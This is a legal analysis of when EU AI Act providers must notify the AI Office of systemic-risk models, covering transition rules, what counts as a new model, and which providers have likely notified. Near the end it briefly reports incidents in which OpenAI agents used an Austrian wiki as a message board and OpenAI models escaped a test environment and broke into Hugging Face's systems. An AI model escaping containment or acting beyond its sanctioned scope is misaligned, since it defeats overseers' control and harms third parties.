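Several provisions of the Act suggest there is no duty to notify a model still in training. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes research and prototyping before release, and only someone who places a model on the market is a provider. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. According to recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers' obligations should apply once their models are on the market. On a literal reading, the company in the example had no general-purpose model in March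 and was not yet a provider.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads these exclusions strictly, treating the Act as regulating only models that are on the EU market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a similar interpretation of Article 2(8). It places planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act if they come before any internal or external deployment. Another version of that text, in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, is more cautious. It gives only experimentation and planning as examples, and concludes that they do not trigger the Act by themselves. Both organisations are discussing the Act's general scope rather than the timing of notifications.

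The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. In its answers, it also describes the Act as regulating models on the EU market "including their development and use". On this view, a company training a model for the EU market already has a model to notify.

The Commission seems to have the better argument on notification. Article 52(1) covers a condition that "will be met". If the duty could arise only after release, those words would matter only for models that pass the threshold through later training. Recital 112 would then make little sense, since it describes providers who know before training ends that their model will pass the threshold. A specific rule about timing also normally takes priority over a general rule about scope.

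The argument is weaker for the other duties, such as assessing systemic risks during training. For these duties, the Commission relies on recitals 114 and 115, which refer to the model's entire lifecycle, and the strict reading is more persuasive. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

Until it does, providers have good reason to notify early. A notification mainly requires a compute estimate and an explanation of the method, and a provider that notifies late may be fined.

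### Unfinished, internal and restricted models

Suppose the company in the example abandons its run on 20 April, after about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. It was still right to notify in March, because it then expected to pass the threshold. But the model never meets the compute condition, so the extra duties don't start. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification, and the company would presumably tell the AI Office what happened.

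If the company had cancelled the run on 5 March, before notifying, it would apparently have had nothing to notify. But if it later used the unfinished model as the starting point for another one, the 6 × 10^24 FLOP already used would count towards the new model's total.

Companies often use their models internally before release. Pistillo (2025) notes in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. On the Commission's reading, such a delay does not affect the notification, because a company that plans to release a model in the EU must notify before the model is finished.

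The difficult case is a model that its developer never intends to release. According to the European Commission, internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least" if that use is essential for a product or service the company provides to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. So an AI company that runs its EU customer service on an unreleased model would probably have to notify it.

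It is less clear what happens if a company uses an unreleased model to develop its next one, and the Commission's examples don't resolve this. Pistillo cites a statement that Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to help develop later generations. If an internal model writes much of the training code for a model the company sells in the EU, it is arguably essential to that product. But customers never use the internal model, and the company could have hired more engineers instead.

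It is unclear whether all internal use of a systemic-risk model counts as placing it on the market. Recital 97's exception for internal use does not cover these models, which could imply that it does. However, a company that uses a model only in its own offices in California does not seem to supply it to anyone in the EU.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. One can argue that it does, for example because a company can put a system into service for its own use or because people in the EU may use the system's output. These arguments work better for AI systems than for models, and the duty to notify applies to models. The arguments against coverage are that the Act excludes development before release and that Article 2(6) separately excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research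 argues that the Act can apply to internal AI systems, but is also uncertain whether it applies to internal general-purpose models.

Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity places it on the market. One of the European Commission's examples is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a company that gives ten European banks early access to a model has placed it on the market, even if the public can't use it. It is less clear whether free access for outside researchers who only test the model before release counts, because the company could argue that this is still part of development.

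A company that keeps its model out of the EU has not placed it on the market there and doesn't have to notify it. But the model may still reach the EU in another company's product. For example, an American developer might supply a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an application and sells that in Germany. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the American developer to be its provider.

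The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' systems. The Canadian company then becomes the provider and would have to notify the model if it is above the threshold. But it may not know the training compute, and the guidelines do not explain how it should estimate this. Their fallback figures for undisclosed compute are for companies that modify a model.

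The developer might also change its mind and launch in the EU a year after training. Read literally, Article 52(1) would make its notification late from the start, because the model would have passed the threshold long before. It would be more sensible to start the two weeks when the developer decides to enter the EU market. The Commission did something similar in August 2025, when it gave providers of trained but unreleased models two weeks from the date the duty began to apply.

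## Models already on the market before August 2025

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025. For general-purpose models that were on the EU market before that date, Article 111(3) of the Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to take "the necessary steps" to comply. This transition period could cover most of the large models that outsiders have counted.

### Whether the delay covers notification

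Article 111(3) refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without singling any out, so it includes the duty to notify even though it does not mention it. When lawmakers wanted a narrower delay, they named the duty concerned, as in Article 111(4), which sets a deadline only for Article 50(2), on marking synthetic content.

The Commission does not seem to have stated outright that the delay covers notification, but its documents suggest that it does. In its guidelines, it asked for notifications in August 2025 only from companies whose models were due to reach the market after 2 August. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it writes that older models "only need to be compliant with the AI Act starting from 2 August 2027", which makes a separate, earlier date for notification unlikely.

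A company that had not notified an older model by the end of 2026 was probably not in breach. Article 111(3) sets an August 2027 deadline for taking steps to comply and no interim date, so a provider that notifies in July 2027 has still met it. However, the article does not literally postpone the start of the duties. One could therefore argue that they have applied to older models since 2025, and that providers should take easy steps early, including notification, which mainly requires a compute estimate.

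Article 111(3) delays the provider's obligations but apparently not the model's classification, since nothing in it takes older models out of the systemic-risk class. GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts above the compute threshold, has presumably belonged to the class since August 2025, even though OpenAI did not yet have to notify the AI Office. There may therefore be far fewer notifications than models in the class.

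The notification deadline for older models is also slightly unclear. In August 2025, the Commission gave companies two weeks to notify from the day the duty began to apply. If it did the same in 2027, providers of older models would have until 16 August. But Article 111(3) requires them to comply by 2 August 2027, so it would be safer to notify before then.

### The date that matters

A model falls into this category based on when it reached the EU market, not on when the provider trained it or when it passed the compute threshold.

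Releasing a model eight days later can bring its notification deadline forward by almost two years. For example, suppose two companies each finished training a model in June 2025 at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company that released its model in the EU on 30 July 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to notify, while the one that waited until 7 August had to notify by 16 August 2025.

A release outside the EU does not count. The delay does not apply to a model that a company launched in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU that September, because the model was not on the EU market before the August cutoff.

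### What providers of older models may leave undone

Some of the Act's duties are hard to meet for a model trained years ago. The provider may not have kept records of its training data, and it can't go back and respect a copyright reservation that it ignored in 2023.

The European Commission makes a concession for these cases in its guidelines. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" material (alter a finished model to remove the influence of particular data), in three situations:

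- it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past
- some of the information about the training data is not available
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and in its public summary of the training content. Summaries for older models are due by 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that cannot complete part of a summary despite its best efforts must likewise state the gap and explain it.

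None of this seems to excuse a provider from notifying the AI Office. A provider that has lost its records of which websites it crawled can usually still estimate its training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens.

The concession seems to give providers only a weak argument against retraining a model that turns out to be dangerous. The Commission wants providers to put their justification in the copyright policy and the training summary, neither of which deals with systemic risks, so it was probably thinking only of training data.

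### One pre-training run, one model

How much the delay matters depends on what counts as the same model. Over two years, companies usually fine-tune a model, add reinforcement learning and release new versions, often under new names. If every version counted as a new model, the delay would soon apply only to products that few people use.

*GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that the Act does not clearly address whether changes made to an older model after 2 August 2025 could end the benefit of what the briefing calls the "legacy clause". It links this to the question of what counts as a new model, which the guidelines were meant to clarify.

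The European Commission defines a model broadly. It treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, which it describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the same provider later develops from that run, or has someone else develop on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model.

The guidelines then apply Article 111(3) to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Together, these two statements mean that a version released in 2026 can benefit from the delay if an earlier version built from the same training run was on the EU market before August 2025.

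The Commission accepts that not every large release is a new model, and that the transition period may still apply to a "release" happening now. Its page of answers on the Act has included this question since at least October 2025, when someone printed a copy.

The European Commission's reason for this rule is legal certainty. Companies often make small changes to models after release, and sometimes larger ones, and the Commission finds it hard to say which of these should count as creating a new model. A pre-training run is at least a distinct event that a company can identify in its own records. The Commission expects understanding of the technology to develop and presents the rule as its position "for now".

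For the most part, only providers can be certain whether a release is a new model. The Commission acknowledges that determining this may require non-public technical details about training. A customer or researcher who sees a new version of a chatbot has no reliable way to find out which training run produced it.

The Act's treatment of high-risk AI systems offers some support for the Commission's reading. According to the Commission, high-risk systems already on the market generally come under the Act only if somebody significantly modifies them. Lawmakers therefore knew how to make an exemption depend on modification, but they gave the exemption for general-purpose models a fixed end date instead. This doesn't prove that they expected a company to keep releasing more capable versions under the exemption, and they may not have thought about it.

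### How the rule applies to particular cases

The following cases are hypothetical. They assume that each model is above the compute threshold and that its provider sells it in the EU.

| Case | Same model as before? | When notification is due |
|---|---|---|
| A company released a model in May 2025 and never updated it | Yes | By 2 August 2027 |
| In March 2026, the company releases a version with more reinforcement learning, built on the same run | Yes | By 2 August 2027 |
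| In 2026, the company does a new pre-training run and sells the result under the old name | No | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| A run ended in early 2025, but no version reached the EU market until September 2025 | No earlier model on the market | By 16 August 2025 |
| In 2026, another company modifies the May 2025 model, using more than a third of its training compute | No, it has a new provider | Within two weeks of knowing that the modification will pass the limit |

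The product's name is irrelevant in all of these cases, because a company can go from version 4 to version 5 without starting a new model, or start a new model and call it version 4.1.

The rule produces some odd results. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the company trains it further in 2026 with another 3 × 10^24. The new total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts the model in the systemic-risk class. But because it is still the same model, the company can apparently wait until August 2027 to notify, even though the model passed the threshold after the duty began.

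Whether the delay applies also depends on which company does the further training. If Meta added 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to Llama 3.1 405B in 2026, it could use the delay because it would be developing its own older model. A different company doing the same work would pass the one-third limit, become a provider and have to notify within two weeks.

Some models are hard to classify as existing or new. A company might continue training a 2024 model on another ten trillion tokens of general data. The second run builds on the first, which suggests that the result is the same model, but it is also a large run that builds general capabilities, which is how the Commission describes the start of a new model. The more compute the second run uses relative to the first, the harder it is to call it further development of the old model.

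Distillation raises a similar problem. The European Commission mentions it, along with merging weights, among the techniques that make it difficult to distinguish one model from another. If a company trains a small model from scratch on the outputs of its 2024 flagship, the small model has its own weights and training run. It would be more natural to treat it as new, but a company that wants more time to comply could argue that it is "downstream" of the older run.

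### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to notify began. Whether the delay applies depends on which pre-training run OpenAI used. If the run was new, GPT-5 was a trained but unreleased model on 2 August, and OpenAI had to notify the AI Office by 16 August. If OpenAI had used the same run for a model it was already selling in the EU, it has until August 2027. The answer may differ among the several models in the GPT-5 family.

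The European think tank Open Future treated the release date as decisive. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) grouped GPT-5 with Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series as models released after the rules took effect, and criticized their developers for not publishing meaningful summaries of the training data. The criticism of OpenAI is correct only if GPT-5 was a new model in the Commission's sense. Otherwise, OpenAI did not yet owe a summary or a notification.

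OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly which pre-training run GPT-5 came from. On its help page *EU AI Act*, the company says it publishes training summaries to meet its obligations, but it does not discuss the transition period. The Commission's answer about new releases was online two months after GPT-5 came out and closely fits the model's situation, but it does not name any product.

An estimate of GPT-5's training compute would not show whether the delay applies either. It could show that the model is above 10^25 FLOP, and therefore that OpenAI has to notify the AI Office of it at some point. But a model could reach the same total through a single new run or through an old run followed by a lot of later reinforcement learning, and only in the second case could it benefit from the delay.

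OpenAI has been clearer about GPT-5.2, a later model in the series. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and reached the EU market on 11 December 2025. The summary also covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle, which is the Commission's term. OpenAI therefore seems to regard GPT-5.2 as a new model, although its name suggests a small update to GPT-5.

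Two other details in the summary fit this. OpenAI crawled training data for GPT-5.2 until about August 2025, the month it released GPT-5, and it used GPT-5 to generate some of the synthetic training data. Neither detail is conclusive, because a company can add recent or synthetic data during the later training of an older model. The use of GPT-5's outputs does suggest that OpenAI does not consider a new model to be a version of an older one just because it was trained on the older model's outputs.

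All of this concerns GPT-5.2, and the origin of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is still unresolved. The training summaries provide some indirect evidence and are more useful here than notifications because they are public. The same delay applies to the summaries, so a missing one could indicate that a company is relying on the delay.

For the first year, though, outsiders could infer almost nothing from a missing summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026, even for models released well after the duty began. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is labelled a first version and dates from 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could impose fines.

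In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, lists the summaries it has found and the models for which it thinks one is missing. By 2 December 2026, it listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing. Those found included summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and several other OpenAI models, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were in neither group.

That would make sense if OpenAI and the researchers both considered GPT-5 an older model. AIAL's earlier *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explicitly excluded models for which enforcement starts in 2027 from its count. But the tracker gives no reason for omitting GPT-5, and AIAL describes its list of missing summaries as preliminary and found summaries very difficult to locate. The evidence weakly suggests that OpenAI is relying on the delay for GPT-5, but does not establish it.

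### Other releases near the date

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in the same week as GPT-5. Its name suggests an update to Claude Opus 4, which was already available and which Epoch AI puts above the threshold. If Anthropic made the new version by training Claude Opus 4 further, the two count as one model and Anthropic has until August 2027 to comply. But AIAL lists Claude Opus 4.1 among the models with a missing summary, which implies that it considers the model new.

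The same list includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, although Google launched the Gemini 2.5 generation before August 2025. It also includes GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released that August with downloadable weights. These entries are AIAL's judgements about training summaries, which are also required for general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They do not establish that a company failed to notify the AI Office.

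Companies also group their models differently, which makes comparisons harder. AIAL found that Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, often with different market placement dates. A separate date suggests that the company regards the release as a new model, but the company may also have found it simpler to write one document per release.

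The same problem arises with models that are clearly too recent to qualify for the delay. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL noted that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Luna is Sol's base model, but it could not tell whether this was the case. It decided to treat such models as separate in future assessments, partly because it thinks both pose systemic risks. This is sensible for a research group that can't see the training records, but it isn't the Commission's rule.

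### Can companies postpone their duties?

Under this rule, a company with a strong pre-training run from early 2025 could keep improving the model until July 2027 and release each version without notifying the AI Office. It could also put off the other duties for systemic-risk models, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers now get a large share of their progress from training done after pre-training, so a 2027 version might be far more capable than the one on the market in August 2025.

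Such a company would not be breaking the rules as the Commission interprets them. But the Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, and a court could find that a much more capable version is a new model, whatever model it was built from.

The Commission's reason for the rule is also questionable. The Commission says it is hard to separate relevant from irrelevant modifications, yet it did so for other companies with the one-third limit. It could have used the same fraction to decide when a provider's own update becomes a new model.

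The one-third limit decides when responsibility passes to a second company, but a provider that updates its own model is responsible either way. Outside the transition period, it also has to keep assessing the model's risks after every change. Treating each major update as a new model would therefore add little protection in the long run. The rule causes trouble mainly during the two years when older models have extra time to comply.

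Companies have strong commercial reasons to start new training runs, which let them change the architecture, use newer data and train a larger model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both state, as the GPT-5.2 summary does, that the model is not a modification of a prior model. The three summaries cover flagship releases between December 2025 and September 2026. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, but the company had little reason to falsely describe a model as new, because doing so would give up the delay.

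This is good evidence that OpenAI did not keep extending an old training run for its leading products. It is weaker evidence about companies with smaller budgets, which can't afford a new run above 10^25 FLOP every few months and may gain more from extending an old one.

The Code of Practice also limits the effect of the delay. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, and a signatory that applies the Code's risk procedures to every major release will do much of the required work whether or not the delay applies. But the Code is voluntary and does not replace notification, so a signatory could meet its safety commitments and still wait until 2027 to notify the AI Office of an older model.

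Some providers have published training summaries before their deadline. AIAL found summaries from Microsoft for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models from 2023 that almost certainly qualify for the delay. Both models are far below the systemic-risk threshold, so Microsoft did not have to notify the AI Office about them, but the early summaries show that a missing summary for an older model is partly the provider's choice.

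The delay also has a fixed end date of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date, and the European Commission still gave it for older general-purpose models in August 2026. A company that extends an old training run gains at most two years from when the duties began, and only eight months of that remained by December 2026. Lawmakers did postpone the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply, so providers may hope for a similar extension.

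The delay therefore seems to be a modest problem for the most advanced models and a larger one for outsiders trying to check compliance. Companies don't have to disclose that they are relying on it. Asking providers to publish the date of the pre-training run behind each release would be a simple improvement and would reveal little about their methods.

### Which models could still use the delay at the end of 2026

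Many of the best-known large models from before August 2025 could still benefit from the transitional rules for existing models, provided they were on the EU market by then. Whether later releases could also benefit depends on their origin.

| Models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Could use the delay |
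| Later versions that the same provider built on those pre-training runs | Could use the delay |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 | Depends on which pre-training run they came from |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Could not, based on OpenAI's descriptions |

Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 5 probably belong in the last group. Their providers have published training summaries for them, which suggests that the providers think the duties already apply. However, a company may also publish a summary early, as Microsoft did.

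If a company withdraws an older model from the EU market before August 2027, it will presumably never have to notify the AI Office of that model, though this is not entirely clear. Withdrawal is harder for a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released the weights for download and other companies can keep offering copies after Meta stops.

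## Which providers are known to have notified

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any provider seems to have publicly confirmed a notification, and the Commission has not said how many it has received. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have probably each notified the AI Office of at least one model, but outsiders can only infer this from the companies' releases and their dealings with the Office.

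### Grades of evidence

Each provider below gets one of three grades:

- Confirmed: the Commission or the provider has stated that the provider notified a model.
- Inferred: since 2 August 2025, the provider has released a model in the EU that appears to be new and above the compute threshold, and the provider works with the AI Office.
- Unknown: there is too little public evidence to say.

A provider graded "inferred" has probably sent at least one notification, but it may have failed to notify the AI Office of another model, because the duty applies to each model separately. The main reason to expect compliance is that notifying takes little effort. A company that already discusses its best models with the AI Office would gain little by withholding a compute estimate and would risk a fine.

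"Unknown" is not an accusation. A company may have no new model above the threshold, or none on the EU market.

A worldwide launch does not show that a model reached the EU. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. The training summaries are more useful here because some give the date a model reached the EU market.

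Published lists of systemic-risk models are good evidence that a company makes such models, but not that it has notified the AI Office of any. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An introduction to the Code's Safety and Security chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. All seven models came out before August 2025, so their providers can probably wait until August 2027 to notify the Office.

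### What the Commission has said about notifications

The Commission came closest to a statement on notifications in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its AI Act help site. It gives notification as an example of what providers must do, adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and writes that the AI Office has "therefore received information" since 2025.

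The word "therefore" suggests that this information included notifications. Several companies released new flagship models that year, so it would be surprising if no notifications had arrived. But the sentence would also be true if the AI Office had received only the documents that signatories send under the Code.

The Commission must have some idea of how many relevant providers there are, because it says that "most" of them have signed. It could have worked this out from notifications or from public information about who trains large models.

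The European Commission's reported answer to a parliamentary question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, contains no figure for notifications, though Müller does not seem to have asked for one. He asked how many officials work on advanced models and whether the EU has the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answered that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

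In September 2026, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) and Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) both attribute this to the German technology site heise, so they amount to one source.

An answer would have been useful because a company has to notify only models that it offers, or plans to offer, in the EU. But the refusal is weak evidence about notifications, since journalists were asking about security incidents involving AI agents, and the Commission may simply have been unwilling to discuss details of particular models.

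The Commission sometimes confirms that a named company has filed a document. On 7 September it told Reuters that OpenAI had submitted an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, as Cornelißen recounts. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The Commission does not seem to have confirmed any company's notification in this way, perhaps because journalists were more interested in the incidents.

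The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The Office therefore seems to have had a working idea of which companies provided such models.

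Notifications would be the simplest basis for such a list, but the Office could also have used Code signatures or public compute estimates. It may also have let companies decide whether the additional questions applied to them.

### Why signing the Code does not prove a notification

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that six large providers have signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Soares adds that X, the social network in the same group as xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and that Meta has not signed at all.

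A company signs the Code once for all its models, but has to notify the AI Office of each systemic-risk model separately. A company that signed in 2025 and has since released three such models should have sent three notifications, but its signature doesn't show whether it sent any.

Some signatories may also have nothing to notify, since only the Safety and Security chapter is limited to the most advanced models.

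This makes xAI's partial signature more informative than a full one. A company is unlikely to sign only the Safety and Security chapter unless it has a systemic-risk model or expects to have one soon. But it could still have signed without notifying, especially if its only such model was on the market before August 2025.

The Code also gives the AI Office another way to learn about a model. In April 2026, Regnier said that Anthropic's commitment to the Code includes a duty to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. The Commission therefore expects signatories to address the risks of models that they might not have to notify. It may say that it has received information about a model without having received a notification.

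Signing the Code makes a provider more likely to notify the AI Office of a new model. If a signatory sent the Office the Code's report on the model without a notification, the report would be evidence of the signatory's breach.

### The record by provider

| Provider | Model released since 2 August 2025 that appears to exceed the threshold | Code of Practice | Public statement on notification | Grade |
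|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Signed | None known | Inferred |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Signed | None known | Inferred |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Signed | None known | Inferred |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Signed | None known | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | Possibly Mistral Large 3 | Signed | None known | Unknown |
| xAI | Later versions of Grok, which may come from an older training run | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | None known | Unknown |
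| Meta | Unclear | Not signed | None known | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unclear | Signed | None known | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | Unclear | Not among the signatories that Soares names | None known | Unknown |

#### OpenAI

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. Its training summaries describe GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as new models, and flagships this recent are very unlikely to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

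By filing its incident report, OpenAI also seems to have accepted that it provides a systemic-risk model, since Article 55 requires such reports only from providers of these models. But it may have filed the report to meet its commitments under the Code, and the agents may have run on a model that it did not yet have to notify.

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier confirmed the offer and welcomed the company's transparency, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Offering access is different from notifying, and OpenAI would not have needed to notify the model separately if it built GPT-5.5 Cyber from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.5.

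#### Anthropic and Google

The main evidence that Anthropic has notified the AI Office is its training summary for Claude Opus 5. The Commission has also repeatedly confirmed that it is in contact with Anthropic. Most public information about these contacts concerns Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from general release. Mythos is weaker evidence of a notification than Claude Opus 5, as explained below.

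Google has probably notified the AI Office of Gemini 3 Pro, though its dealings with the office are less well documented than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google signed the full Code of Practice and has published a training summary for the model. Notification is the least demanding of its duties, so it would be odd for Google to skip it for a new flagship model.

As a rough estimate, the AI Office should have received five notifications from these three companies: three from OpenAI, if all three of its flagships are above the threshold, and one each from Anthropic and Google. The true number should be higher, because these companies have released other models and, on the Commission's reading, must also notify the AI Office of models they are still training for the EU market.

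#### Mistral AI

Mistral Large 3 could be above or below the threshold. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, an entry in the company's model register, gives the release date as 2 December 2025 and classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model". That label would fit in either case, since every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model.

According to The Decoder, Mistral trained the model on about 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters are active for each token. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 96 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 48 days in 8-bit. Either duration is possible for a large training run.

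The number of active parameters suggests a lower total. With 41 billion active parameters, the model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI put the previous model, Mistral Large 2, at about twice the threshold, but that doesn't mean its successor is above it too. Mistral may therefore have had nothing to notify.

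#### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI is a borderline case. Grok 4 is far above the threshold, but xAI released it in July 2025, so the transition period could cover it and any later versions built on the same run. xAI has probably started a new run since then, given how quickly its competitors have done so, but there is too little evidence about any particular model to raise the grade.

Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, but the developer of each model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, remains its provider and must notify the AI Office. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, but it is unclear whether either has released a new one above the threshold in the EU.

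### Models outside the EU market

It is hard to tell from public statements whether a company has notified a model, and Claude Mythos is an example. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic postponed its full release.

Nine days later, Regnier told reporters that the Commission needed information about the model's risks and had already received "certain information" from Anthropic, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic over risks of AI model Mythos* (2026). At the end of May, officials were still planning to meet the company in San Francisco to learn more, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

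This does not show whether Anthropic had notified the AI Office. The Office could have received a notification months earlier and still have known little about what Mythos could do, because a notification does not have to include a risk assessment. Anthropic could also have provided the "certain information" in a briefing or under the Code rather than in a notification.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had to notify the AI Office about Mythos at that point. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* assumes that the model would fall into the systemic-risk class. Its capabilities very likely put it there, but the duty to notify also depends on whether Anthropic offered the model in the EU or planned to.

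*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, questions whether the EU had any remit over Mythos. It describes as unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that somebody uses to break into computers there. The Act's rule on output used in the EU concerns AI systems, and it doesn't easily make a foreign model count as one that its developer has placed on the EU market.

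Schaefer reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that top American banks had received access to Mythos by the time European banks were raising the alarm about it. Anthropic apparently did not have to notify the AI Office of the model if no customer in the EU had access and it had no plans to change this. But if an American bank used Mythos to test its systems in Frankfurt, Anthropic might have supplied the model for use in the EU, and so might have had to notify.

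The Commission kept asking for access. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

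By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. This does not show that Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 on the EU market, because giving a public agency access for testing may not count as commercial supply.

A similar dispute concerns models that companies are still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relying on a Euronews report, says that experts generally think the Act does not apply to such incidents before a model is released, but that a Commission official argued it can apply if the escape affects the EU market.

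A company that shares the experts' view might also believe that it does not have to notify the AI Office of an unreleased model. That would be risky if it plans to sell the model in the EU. Its argument is stronger if it plans to keep the model internal, and the AI Office might then not learn that the model exists until something goes wrong.

### Companies that have not signed the Code

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not affect its duty to notify, but it makes notification more important. The AI Office does not receive the Code's regular model reports from Meta, so a notification may be the first document it gets about a new Meta model. Outsiders also lack the indirect evidence of notification that a signature would provide.

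More than 30 smaller companies had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Most of them probably have no model above 10^25 FLOP, since few companies can afford to train one, but the Office could easily have missed a company that does.

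Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, but only once it becomes aware of the model. The Commission is unlikely to overlook a well-known company's flagship, but it could miss a model from a less prominent company that crossed the threshold by training an existing model further and didn't announce how much compute it used.

### Open-weight models

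Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The exemptions for open-source models do not remove the duty to notify, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act already covers most of the problems that open-weight models raise. It considers enforcement the harder problem, because people can download the models across the EU's borders. CEPS estimates that open-source models take about six months to match a new frontier capability.

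Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters and sometimes the number of training tokens. When both are public, the AI Office can estimate the training compute itself and ask why it has received no notification. This is much harder for closed models.

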